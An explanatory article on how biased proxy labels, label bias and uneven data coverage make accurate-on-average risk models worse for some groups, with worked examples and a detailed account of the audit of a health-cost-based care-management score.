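# How biased proxies, label bias and uneven data coverage disadvantage groups in models that are accurate on average

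## What the model is trained to do and how group differences are measured

A risk model is a formula that uses what an institution already knows about a person to estimate how likely an event is, such as an illness, a hospital stay, a missed loan payment or a new arrest. Hospitals use these models to choose whom to call in for a scan or offer extra nursing, and lenders and parole boards use them too. Developers usually judge a model by its performance across everyone it scores, which can look excellent even when the model does badly for one part of the population. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) calls this hidden stratification. Much of the problem starts in the data the model learns from.

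### From records to a decision

The US Veterans Health Administration runs a set of models called Care Assessment Need (CAN), which help primary care teams spot patients at risk of a hospital stay or death. CAN follows the usual steps from a medical record to a decision.

*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* lists the inputs, or features, that CAN takes from the record: demographics, vital signs, medical conditions, laboratory results, dispensed drugs and earlier use of the health service. Race and ethnicity are not included. A model learns from past cases with known outcomes, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict is called the label. CAN has three labels (admission, death, and either of the two), each over 90 days and over one year, so there are six models.

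Training then fits the formula to the past cases. The standard method is average-error training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation. Write xᵢ for the features of patient i, yᵢ for the label and f for the formula. Training searches for the f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

mean error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of records and the loss is a penalty for missing the label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; most models use a smoother penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Nothing in the expression refers to groups. With two groups, A and B, the same sum splits into two parts:

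mean error = (n_A/n) × mean error in A + (n_B/n) × mean error in B

Each group therefore counts in proportion to its number of records. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) experimented on seven datasets and trained all their models for accuracy alone.

The trained model produces a CAN score, a percentile from 0 to 99 that ranks a patient against other patients but does not directly give a probability. According to *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations*, a score of 80 corresponds to a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death in the next year.

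Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score at which to act. The same study of preoperative conversations set it at 80, because admissions and deaths rose steeply from there, while *Risk of Hospital Readmissions and Association With Receipt of Post‐Hospitalization Care Coordination* counted veterans as high-risk from 85. Lung cancer screening has a more principled rule. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that the recommended threshold of 2% estimated risk is the point where the expected harms of a scan equal its expected benefits. A programme with a fixed number of places has less choice, since its threshold falls wherever the places run out. People just below the threshold don't get the scan or the nurse, so a score that is slightly too low for one group can deprive its members of care.

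### The target of interest and the label

A care team wants to know which patients need more care or would gain most from it, but no field in the record holds that information. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the target, which is what a system claims to predict, from the label, which is the classification that testing, coding and documentation produced. Often, as in this case, nobody recorded the target.

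The Care Assessment Need (CAN) score, for example, uses admission and death as its labels rather than need itself. Death is a nearly unambiguous label, but admission depends on whether a person seeks care and whether a doctor sends them to the hospital, as well as on illness. The preoperative study reports that a significant portion of patients with high scores have no life-threatening illness and score high because of serious mental illness or frequent admissions.

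Small choices in how analysts build a label can change what the model learns. Coots and colleagues trained diabetes risk models on a US health survey of about 18,000 adults, using a label that combined a blood test with each person's own report of a doctor's diagnosis. They point out that if the label had used only the reported diagnosis, the models would have predicted diagnosis more than disease, and could have underestimated risk in groups with less access to care. The same problem is more severe in criminal justice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures in which US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people labeled "did not reoffend" presumably did reoffend but were never caught.

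Label bias is a mismatch between label and target that differs between groups. A mismatch that is equally large in every group makes the model worse without disadvantaging one group in particular. If doctors underdiagnose chronic kidney disease in women, as in an example from *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, a model trained on their diagnoses will systematically underpredict women's risk. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduce label bias and measure it with a "flip factor", the share of positive cases in the disadvantaged group whose labels they switch to negative.

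### Two meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has two meanings in the literature. Adebamowo and colleagues define it as a measurable variable that stands in for something harder to observe, as cost does for need or a documented diagnosis does for disease. When a model learns to predict such a variable, the variable is called a proxy label. Ceccon and colleagues use "proxies" for features that correlate with a protected attribute such as gender or race. These proxy features include a first name on a CV, or a browsing history in which no single page is very informative.

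Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives an example that involves both meanings of "proxy". An actuary for a parole board wants to know which prisoners will reoffend, but the data show only who was convicted again. Tschantz grants that predicting reconviction in place of reoffence "could be called 'proxying'", but sets this meaning aside because the paper is about postcodes that can stand in for race. Tschantz also distinguishes a feature's capacity to recreate race from the model's actual use of that feature. A postcode may predict race well in some cities and still have no influence on the score.

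Confusing the two meanings of "proxy" leads to the wrong fix. A model trained to predict cost will still predict cost after the postcode is removed from its inputs. Changing the label from cost to illness keeps the postcode as an input, although it may then do less harm.

### Comparing groups

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 patients and is right for 95% of the 9,000 in group A and 75% of the 1,000 in group B. It gets 8,550 + 750 = 9,300 patients right, so its overall accuracy is 93%. The error rate in group B is five times that in group A, yet overall accuracy is only two points below group A's. Training on average error also doesn't distinguish between mistakes in the two groups. If the loss simply counts mistakes, a one-point gain in accuracy in group A corrects 90 of them, which offsets a nine-point fall in group B.

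Reporting accuracy by group reveals this gap, but accuracy doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. Matos and colleagues advise against relying on accuracy gaps for that reason, and because the gaps depend on the threshold. Research on healthcare models mostly uses four other measures.

| Measure | Definition | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | At each score, the outcome occurs as often as predicted in every group | Of 100 women with a predicted diabetes risk of 20%, 20 develop it; so do 20 of 100 men with the same prediction |
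| False negative rate | The share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag | Of 100 people who have lung cancer, 15 scored too low for a scan: 15% |
| False positive rate | The share of people without the outcome whom the model flags | Of 100 people who stay free of diabetes, 8 received a warning: 8% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one | At 0.8, a patient who later went into hospital outscores one who did not in 8 of 10 such pairs |

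An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss serious errors in the predicted risks themselves. For example, halving every predicted risk in group B would not change the AUC within that group, but many of its members would then fall below the threshold. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, warns that a high AUC does not make a poorly calibrated model ready for the clinic.

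The two error rates describe different harms. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that a false negative in diabetes prediction means a person goes without preventive care. False positives use up tests and appointments, and if there are enough of them, clinicians learn to ignore warnings. False negative rates can differ widely between groups. Using data from a US lung screening trial and the 2% threshold, Coots and colleagues found that the model would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people.

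Calibration and equal error rates usually conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have equal averages across groups both for people with the outcome and for people without it. Chouldechova considered scores with a threshold and showed that if flagged people in both groups have the outcome equally often but base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups.

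The second result follows from an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If PPV is 60% and FNR is 30% in both groups, a group with a base rate of 20% must have an FPR of about 12%, while a group with a base rate of 10% must have an FPR of about 5%. Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated for both, but the two findings were compatible. A gap in error rates alone does not show that the data are flawed.

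### What a table by group misses when the label is biased

All of these measures compare the model's predictions with the label. Matos and colleagues point out that such measures are justified only if the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group have chronic kidney disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A, but they have tested group B less and diagnosed only 100. A model that reproduces these diagnoses exactly would miss the other 100 people in group B who have the disease.

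| Model compared with | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Actual disease | 100% | 90% | 0% | 50% |

An auditor who has only the diagnoses sees the first row and finds no problem, although half of the sick people in group B go without help. A better model would do worse in this audit. If it found all 200 sick people in each group, its measured accuracy in group B would drop to 90%, and the 100 undiagnosed patients would count as false alarms, a false positive rate of 11%. The auditor might explain the gap between the groups by the incompatibility result, under which error rates tend to differ when base rates do. The recorded base rates are 20% and 10%, but the actual rates are the same.

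Chouldechova acknowledges that fairness checks on the recorded outcome in the COMPAS data may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. A 2019 audit of a US care-management model found this kind of problem in practice. The model's scores were calibrated by race for health cost but not for illness. Detecting the problem requires a second measurement closer to the intended target, such as a blood test.

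A disparity can therefore enter at several points between the record and the decision. A group may have too little data for the model to learn its patterns. The label may be a poor proxy for the target, as when cost is used to measure need, or it may be a sensible choice but missing or wrong more often for some patients than for others. Inputs can also be unreliable when one group's histories are sparse or its measurements are less exact. Features that reveal group membership can help a model reproduce a biased label more closely.

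## Why groups with little data get higher error

Average-error training weights each group g by its share of the training records, α_g. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge et al., 2021) distinguishes this share from γ_g, the group's share of the population the model will serve. A group is under-represented when α_g is smaller than γ_g, but a small group has little influence even when the two are equal.

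### A shared cut-off

Suppose a hospital wants one cut-off t on a blood test for all its patients. The best cut-off is 5 for 90% of them and 7 for the other 10%, and the loss is the squared distance between t and a group's best cut-off:

average loss = 0.9 × (t − 5)² + 0.1 × (t − 7)²

The minimum is at t = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2, which is the average of the two groups' best cut-offs, weighted by group share.

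| Cut-off t | Loss in the large group | Loss in the small group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 5.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 6.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.0 | 4 | 0 | 3.60 |

At a cut-off of 5.2, the small group's loss is 81 times the large group's. Moving the cut-off to 6 would make the losses equal but raise the average loss from 0.36 to 1, so training that minimises average loss will not produce that cut-off.

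Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would leave the cut-off with the lowest average loss at 5.2. If each group supplied half the records, training would settle on a cut-off of 6. Both groups' losses could fall to zero if the model could apply a different cut-off to each group, and group shares would not matter if 5 were the best cut-off for everyone. Weighting groups by their share of the records therefore harms a small group only when a different rule would suit that group better and the model cannot apply one.

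Most risk models are more flexible than a single cut-off and can fit a separate pattern for a small group. But that pattern has to be estimated from few records, which causes a different kind of error.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to separate these sources of error. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from one population and training a model on each. For every patient there is an optimal prediction, the best that anyone could make from the recorded features. There is also a main prediction, which is the typical output of all those models: their average under squared loss, or their majority vote if the loss counts mistakes. The error in each group then splits into three terms:

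error in group g = noise + bias + variance

| Term | Meaning | Why it may be higher in one group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error that remains even with the optimal prediction | The features carry less information about the outcome in that group | Measure additional features |
| Bias | Loss from the distance between the main and the optimal prediction | The model is too simple to fit that group's pattern | Use a more flexible or different model |
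| Variance | Loss from the scatter of individual models around the main prediction | The group has few records, or its features vary widely, and the model is flexible | Collect more records from that group |

"Bias" here is a statistical term for a model's systematic miss and is unrelated to label bias. The gap between two groups adds up the differences:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

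Differences between groups in bias, variance and noise can cancel, so two groups with equal error may still have different problems. When error is measured by counting mistakes, these terms also carry weights, and the weight on variance can be negative. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and most models trained on different samples of the data predict the wrong one for a patient. A model that departs from this main prediction is then right, so variance lowers the error for that patient.

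The small group's loss of 3.24 in the cut-off example is all bias, since it would persist with unlimited data. Rolf and colleagues give an example where variance matters. Two groups have the same relationship between features and outcome, except that the outcome is higher by a constant amount in one of them. Records from both groups help to estimate the shared relationship, but each group's constant has to be estimated from its own records. The expected squared error in group g is about σ² × (1 + 1/n_g), where σ² is the noise and n_g is the number of records from the group, plus a term that shrinks as the total number of records grows. The 1/n_g term adds about 0.1% to the noise with 900 records, 1% with 100 records and 10% with ten.

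Chen and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors in both unless it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the optimal predictor. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. With the existing features, a model can equalise the errors only by making worse predictions for group A. Adding a new laboratory test might instead lower the error in group B. Chen and colleagues therefore reject methods that equalise error rates by randomising some predictions, at least for clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

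Analysts can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate when there are many features, although noise cancels out when comparing two models on the same data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models on different subsamples of the COMPAS data on reoffending. All 100 made the same prediction for one person and split evenly on another. When they used a more flexible type of model, pairs of models agreed less than 70% of the time for about half of the people in the test set. This instability was nearly the same across racial groups. In a standard income dataset, however, predictions were less stable for men, the larger group, so variance depends on more than the number of records. Cooper and colleagues also found that most datasets used to test fairness methods show little disparity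 after accounting for this instability, so a gap between groups in a single trained model may be due in large part to the sample used to train it.

### Learning curves by group

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve to each group:

error in group g = a × n_g^(−b) + c

The constant a sets how much error a lack of data causes, and b sets how quickly more data removes it. The floor c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise plus any bias the model would still have. To fit the curve, the analyst trains the model many times on subsamples of increasing size, measures each group's error on held-out records and extrapolates.

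In this example, two groups have identical curves, with a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 10%. Group B always supplies a tenth of the records.

| Records from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 13.3 points |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 12.1% | 16.3% | 4.2 points |
| 90,000 and 10,000 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 1.3 points |

The gap nearly disappears even though group B's share of the data stays the same. In the cut-off example, by contrast, adding more data in the same proportions did not narrow the gap. If group B's error had a floor of 15%, the gap would settle at five percentage points no matter how much data was added. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

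One experiment used 32,561 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, without gender as a feature. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and it wrongly flagged 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

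Men had the higher overall error in this task, although they supplied two-thirds of the records. One estimate put the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Among executives and managers, however, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explained men's managerial salaries better, and that a finer breakdown of these jobs might help.

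In the intensive-care task, a model predicted deaths at a Boston hospital from clinical notes on 25,879 adults, with an AUC of 0.81. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the total and white patients made up 71%. Some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed with more training data. Among cancer patients, however, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those in the "Other" category, and the learning curves suggested that more records would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

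Adding data had its clearest effect when the task was to predict readers' ratings from the text of their book reviews. Of the 13,244 reviews, 18% were of books by women. Mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The estimated lowest achievable errors were almost identical (0.0013 and 0.0011), which suggested that the gap came from a shortage of data rather than from noise. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same level. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

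### Few records, records from elsewhere and thin records

Poor coverage can mean that a group has few records, that its records come from a different population, or that each person's record contains little information. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

When a group has few records, a model's estimates for that group have higher variance, and a rigid model mainly fits the majority's pattern. Even a large number of records from another population can lead to wrong predictions, because the features may relate to the outcome differently there. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites British tools for predicting heart disease that were based on the American Framingham study. When researchers checked these tools in British cohorts, calibration varied between White European, South Asian and Black British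 patients.

A group can have higher error because each person's record contains little information. Zhao and colleagues review health programmes that rely on wearable devices and phone apps. Older, rural and poorer people are less likely to own these devices and keep using them, so their data have more gaps. Recruiting more people with equally patchy records reduces variance but not the noise caused by the gaps.

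Published studies often give too little detail to show who is missing. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 clinical AI studies and found that 84% of them, and 44% of the US ones, did not report the ethnic make-up of their data. Geographic coverage is also uneven. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites an earlier survey of 56 deep-learning studies that found no patients from 34 US states. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers participants in studies of more established tools, rather than training data. Of the patient cohorts with a known location, 95% came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries.

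### Small groups in an intensive-care model

A group's share of the training data does not always determine how accurate its predictions are. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) examined a model that several dozen research teams had used as a benchmark, which predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database from the same Boston hospital that supplied the clinical notes above.

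Röösli and colleagues rebuilt the model, tested it on held-out Boston patients and on 6,066 patients at Stanford, and then retrained it on the Stanford data. In Boston it had an AUC of 0.86 and was right for 89.6% of cases, but it identified only a quarter of the patients who died. Since 11.6% of the test cases ended in death, predicting that everyone would survive would have been right 88.4% of the time. Training that minimizes average error also weights outcomes by their share of the records. Deaths were a small share, so missing them added little to the average error.

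Black patients got worse predictions than White patients in all three tests. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, got worse predictions than privately insured patients in two of the three. Mortality does not explain the insurance gap in Boston, where the two groups' death rates were 8.5% and 8.3%.

Black patients' small share of the data explains at most part of the deficit. The Boston cohort had 1,480 Black patients, 568 Hispanic patients and 437 Asian patients, yet the two smaller groups did not show the same deficit. Röösli and colleagues think low representation may contribute but call for more research into the causes. For example, the features may carry less information about Black patients' risk, in which case more records would not close the gap.

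### When a group's share matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a study of medical images, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on a general sample and trained them further. They varied one group's share of the new data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total constant. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and classifying skin lesions.

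The effect of further training on a group's own images varied widely. The chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when the further training included none of their images as when it included only their images. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source. Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the further training data: few images in the original training data, low initial accuracy, and an unusual balance of positive and negative cases.

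Group separability was a better guide. Before its final step, an image model turns each picture into a list of numbers. Alloula and colleagues measured how much these lists differ between two groups among images with the same diagnosis. Their measure, ε, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They proved that if two models differ only in the group shares used to fit the final step, then for each group

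difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01, changing the groups' shares cannot shift a group's accuracy by more than 0.05. The reasoning is similar to that in the cut-off example, where shares stop mattering once the same rule suits both groups. In the experiments, the effect of a group's share tended to grow with separability, though the theorem does not show that a large ε makes shares important.

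The same pattern appeared in two radiology foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks), both trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy, but balancing it by X-ray view or imaging procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points.

Such results could save money on data collection, but they do not show that models serve minority patients well. A group's error may stay the same when its share of the data changes because the error comes from noise. The study also used broad categories such as white and non-white, which can hide differences between smaller groups, and it varied each group's share of a fixed number of images rather than adding new ones.

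### When adding data helps and when it hurts

Rolf and colleagues extend the learning curve so that other groups' records count too:

error in group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term falls as the number of records from the group increases, and the second falls as the total number of records, n, increases. δ_g is the error that remains however much data is added. If the exponents p and q are the same for all groups, average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

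Suppose group B is 10% of the population, σ is 1 for both groups, p is 1 and there is money for 1,000 records. The formula gives group B 25% of them. With 900 records from A and 100 from B, the part of the average error that depends on the split is 0.9/900 + 0.1/100 = 0.0020. With 750 and 250, it is 0.9/750 + 0.1/250 = 0.0016. Over-representing group B lowers its error by more than half and also lowers the average. In the cut-off example, giving the small group a larger share made the average worse because the problem was bias. Here the problem is variance, which an extra record reduces more for the group with fewer records.

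Real data fit this law only roughly. In five datasets, average error changed little over a wide range of group shares, while individual groups' errors changed considerably. It was therefore often possible to lower one group's error without raising the average much. Rolf and colleagues also tried to estimate the best split from a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, but when they planned a dataset eight times as large, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten repetitions.

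The law also assumes that extra records never make a model worse, but records from a different source can. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 training images of skin lesions, and 7,401 of them came from one study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out of the training data raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

In the cut-off example, suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, its best cut-off is 5, and sampling error adds 0.04 to its expected squared loss. Pooling these with 1,000 records from another hospital would halve that to 0.02. If the other hospital's best cut-off is 5.2, the shared cut-off is 5.1, which adds 0.01 to the first hospital's loss. This is less than the 0.02 that pooling removes, so the hospital gains overall. If the other hospital's best cut-off is 6, the shared cut-off is 5.5, which adds 0.25, far more than pooling removes.

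*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied this trade-off with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. The study predicted death from the first 24 hours of data and trained more than 28,000 models in all. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict when a model from one hospital would do badly at another. A better predictor was how easily a second model could tell the two hospitals' records apart. Performance tended to be worse when the records were easier to tell apart, although the correlation was modest (−0.30).

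That test helped choose which hospitals' data to add. Hospital 199 had an AUC of 0.842 with only its own data. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

The results for individual groups were erratic. At hospital 443, adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples caused the swings, and the patient counts support this explanation. Only 42 of the 2,529 patients at hospital 199 were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and getting one more of them right or wrong would change the group's accuracy by about 14 points.

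*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) examined racial groups in the same database. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but it nearly always reduced accuracy for patients in the "Other" category. Across hospitals, the best choice of added data raised accuracy for Black patients by an average of 4.2 points and the worst choice lowered it by 4.1.

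Having a larger share or number of records from a group did not reliably improve accuracy for that group, and neither did choosing similar hospitals. Some groups had so few patients that a real benefit could have gone undetected. Still, these results are evidence against assuming that any extra records from a group will help it, regardless of which hospital they come from.

Tan and colleagues found a closer link with what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that actually has the outcome. When added data reduced this difference, accuracy in minority groups tended to rise. Part of the link is arithmetic, since a model that flags 30% of a group in which 10% have the outcome must be wrong for at least 20% of its members. Still, before developers pool data, they can check whether the new source would move the flagged share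 closer to the group's actual rate or further from it.

More data cannot correct a label that is wrong for one group. Chen and colleagues do not cover biased labels, and their noise, bias and variance terms all measure error against the recorded outcome. In the earlier kidney disease example, 20% of group B had the disease but only 10% had a diagnosis. With more records from group B, the model's average prediction for the group would be more reliably close to 10%. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, label bias did more harm than under-representation.

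## Health cost used as a label for health need

A model can disadvantage a group even when it has plenty of records from every group and predicts its label equally well for all of them, if the label measures something other than what the decision-maker wants to know. The best-documented case is a commercial score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra nursing support. Hospitals used the score to judge how much care a patient would need, although its developers had trained it to predict how much the patient would cost.

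### One cut-off, two levels of illness

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B. A model predicts each patient's spending perfectly, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, A | Admitted, A | Predicted cost, B | Admitted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
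| 3 | $6,000 | No | $4,800 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,400 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $8,000 | Yes |

Patients in group A qualify with four conditions, while patients in group B need five. An auditor who compares predicted with actual spending will find no error in either group.

The size of the gap follows from the spending rates. If c_g is the yearly spending per condition in group g, a predicted cost of s corresponds to s/c_g conditions. At any given score, then:

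conditions in B ÷ conditions in A = (s/c_B) ÷ (s/c_A) = c_A/c_B = 2,000/1,600 = 1.25

At the same score, patients in group B have 25% more conditions than patients in group A. This ratio is the same at every score, so raising or lowering the cut-off doesn't change it. Closing the gap requires either equal spending on equally sick patients, a different label, or a separate cut-off for each group.

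### What the audit found

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a gap of almost this size in a real score. The researchers did not name the product, but tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial model works, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health records. It had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished the analysis.

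The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, about 100,000 patient-years. All had either commercial insurance (71%) or Medicare, the US public scheme mainly for older people. The model used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The label was total medical spending in the year ahead.

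The hospital used the score to select patients for a care-management programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. It automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received a summary of their record and a request to consider enrolling them.

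The audit tested whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome, a property called calibration within groups. The team ran the test twice, once with cost as the outcome and once with the number of active chronic conditions.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
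| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At a given score, costs for Black and White patients differed by only 3–4%, so a hospital that tested the score against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have passed it. But at the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients.

The hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than its White patients with the same number of conditions. After also adjusting for which conditions they had, the difference was $1,144, so about a third of the gap came from the two groups having different illnesses. Black patients generated less spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

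Comparing average scores alone could wrongly suggest that the model favoured Black patients. They scored slightly higher on average, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and their average cost was 12% higher. But they had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20), so their scores should have been higher still.

Since a count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed, the team also looked at clinical measurements. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies suggest that gaps of this size correspond to differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively, in deaths from all causes. Tests of kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia showed the same pattern. Further checks found that the programme had not greatly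 distorted these comparisons by improving the health of people with high scores.

The audit did not measure why the hospital spent less on Black patients. Lack of insurance cannot be the reason, but insured people on low incomes may still struggle with transport, working hours or child care. Discrimination and mistrust may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

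A shortage of records from Black patients is unlikely to explain the illness gap. White patients outnumbered Black patients seven to one in the audit, but Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) that this was not a problem because it reflected the data that exist. The accuracy of the model's cost predictions for Black patients is stronger evidence, because those predictions would probably have been off if the model had failed to learn these patients' patterns from its training data.

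### Changing only the label

To test its explanation, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, with the same inputs and method but different labels. The models predicted total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions active that year, respectively. The team then used the remaining third to see which patients each model placed in its top 3%.

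| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Only the label differed, so this is direct evidence that label choice affects who gets help. All three sets of predictions were highly correlated, but there were still large differences in who ranked in the top group.

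Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar. That is fair for avoidable costs, where the patients chosen by each model accounted for between 18.2% and 21.5% of the total. The models differed more on overall spending and health. Compared with the patients chosen by the model trained on total cost, those chosen by the conditions model accounted for a 27% smaller share of all spending and a 41% larger share of all active conditions. Which difference matters more depends on the purpose of the programme.

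The argument for the conditions label is that its top group is sicker, by the measure closest to the programme's stated purpose. That group's higher Black share does not by itself prove that the model is better.

The original records are private, but the team released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical patterns. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used it to find which patients the commercial score gets wrong. They converted the score into a predicted number of conditions and sorted patients into five clusters by the features that predict illness. Overall, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few in the sickest cluster, which made up a third of all patient-years, and too many in the four healthier clusters.

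The score also understated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for White patients. This gap had two sources. First, 49% of Black patient-years fell in the sickest cluster, compared with 33% of White patient-years, and the score was too low for both races in that cluster. Second, within that cluster, the score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

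Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. Switching the label from cost to conditions reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. But the model trained on cost overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. A label that understates one disadvantaged group's needs may overstate another's, so an audit by race alone can miss part of the problem. These figures are from the synthetic data and may differ for the real patients.

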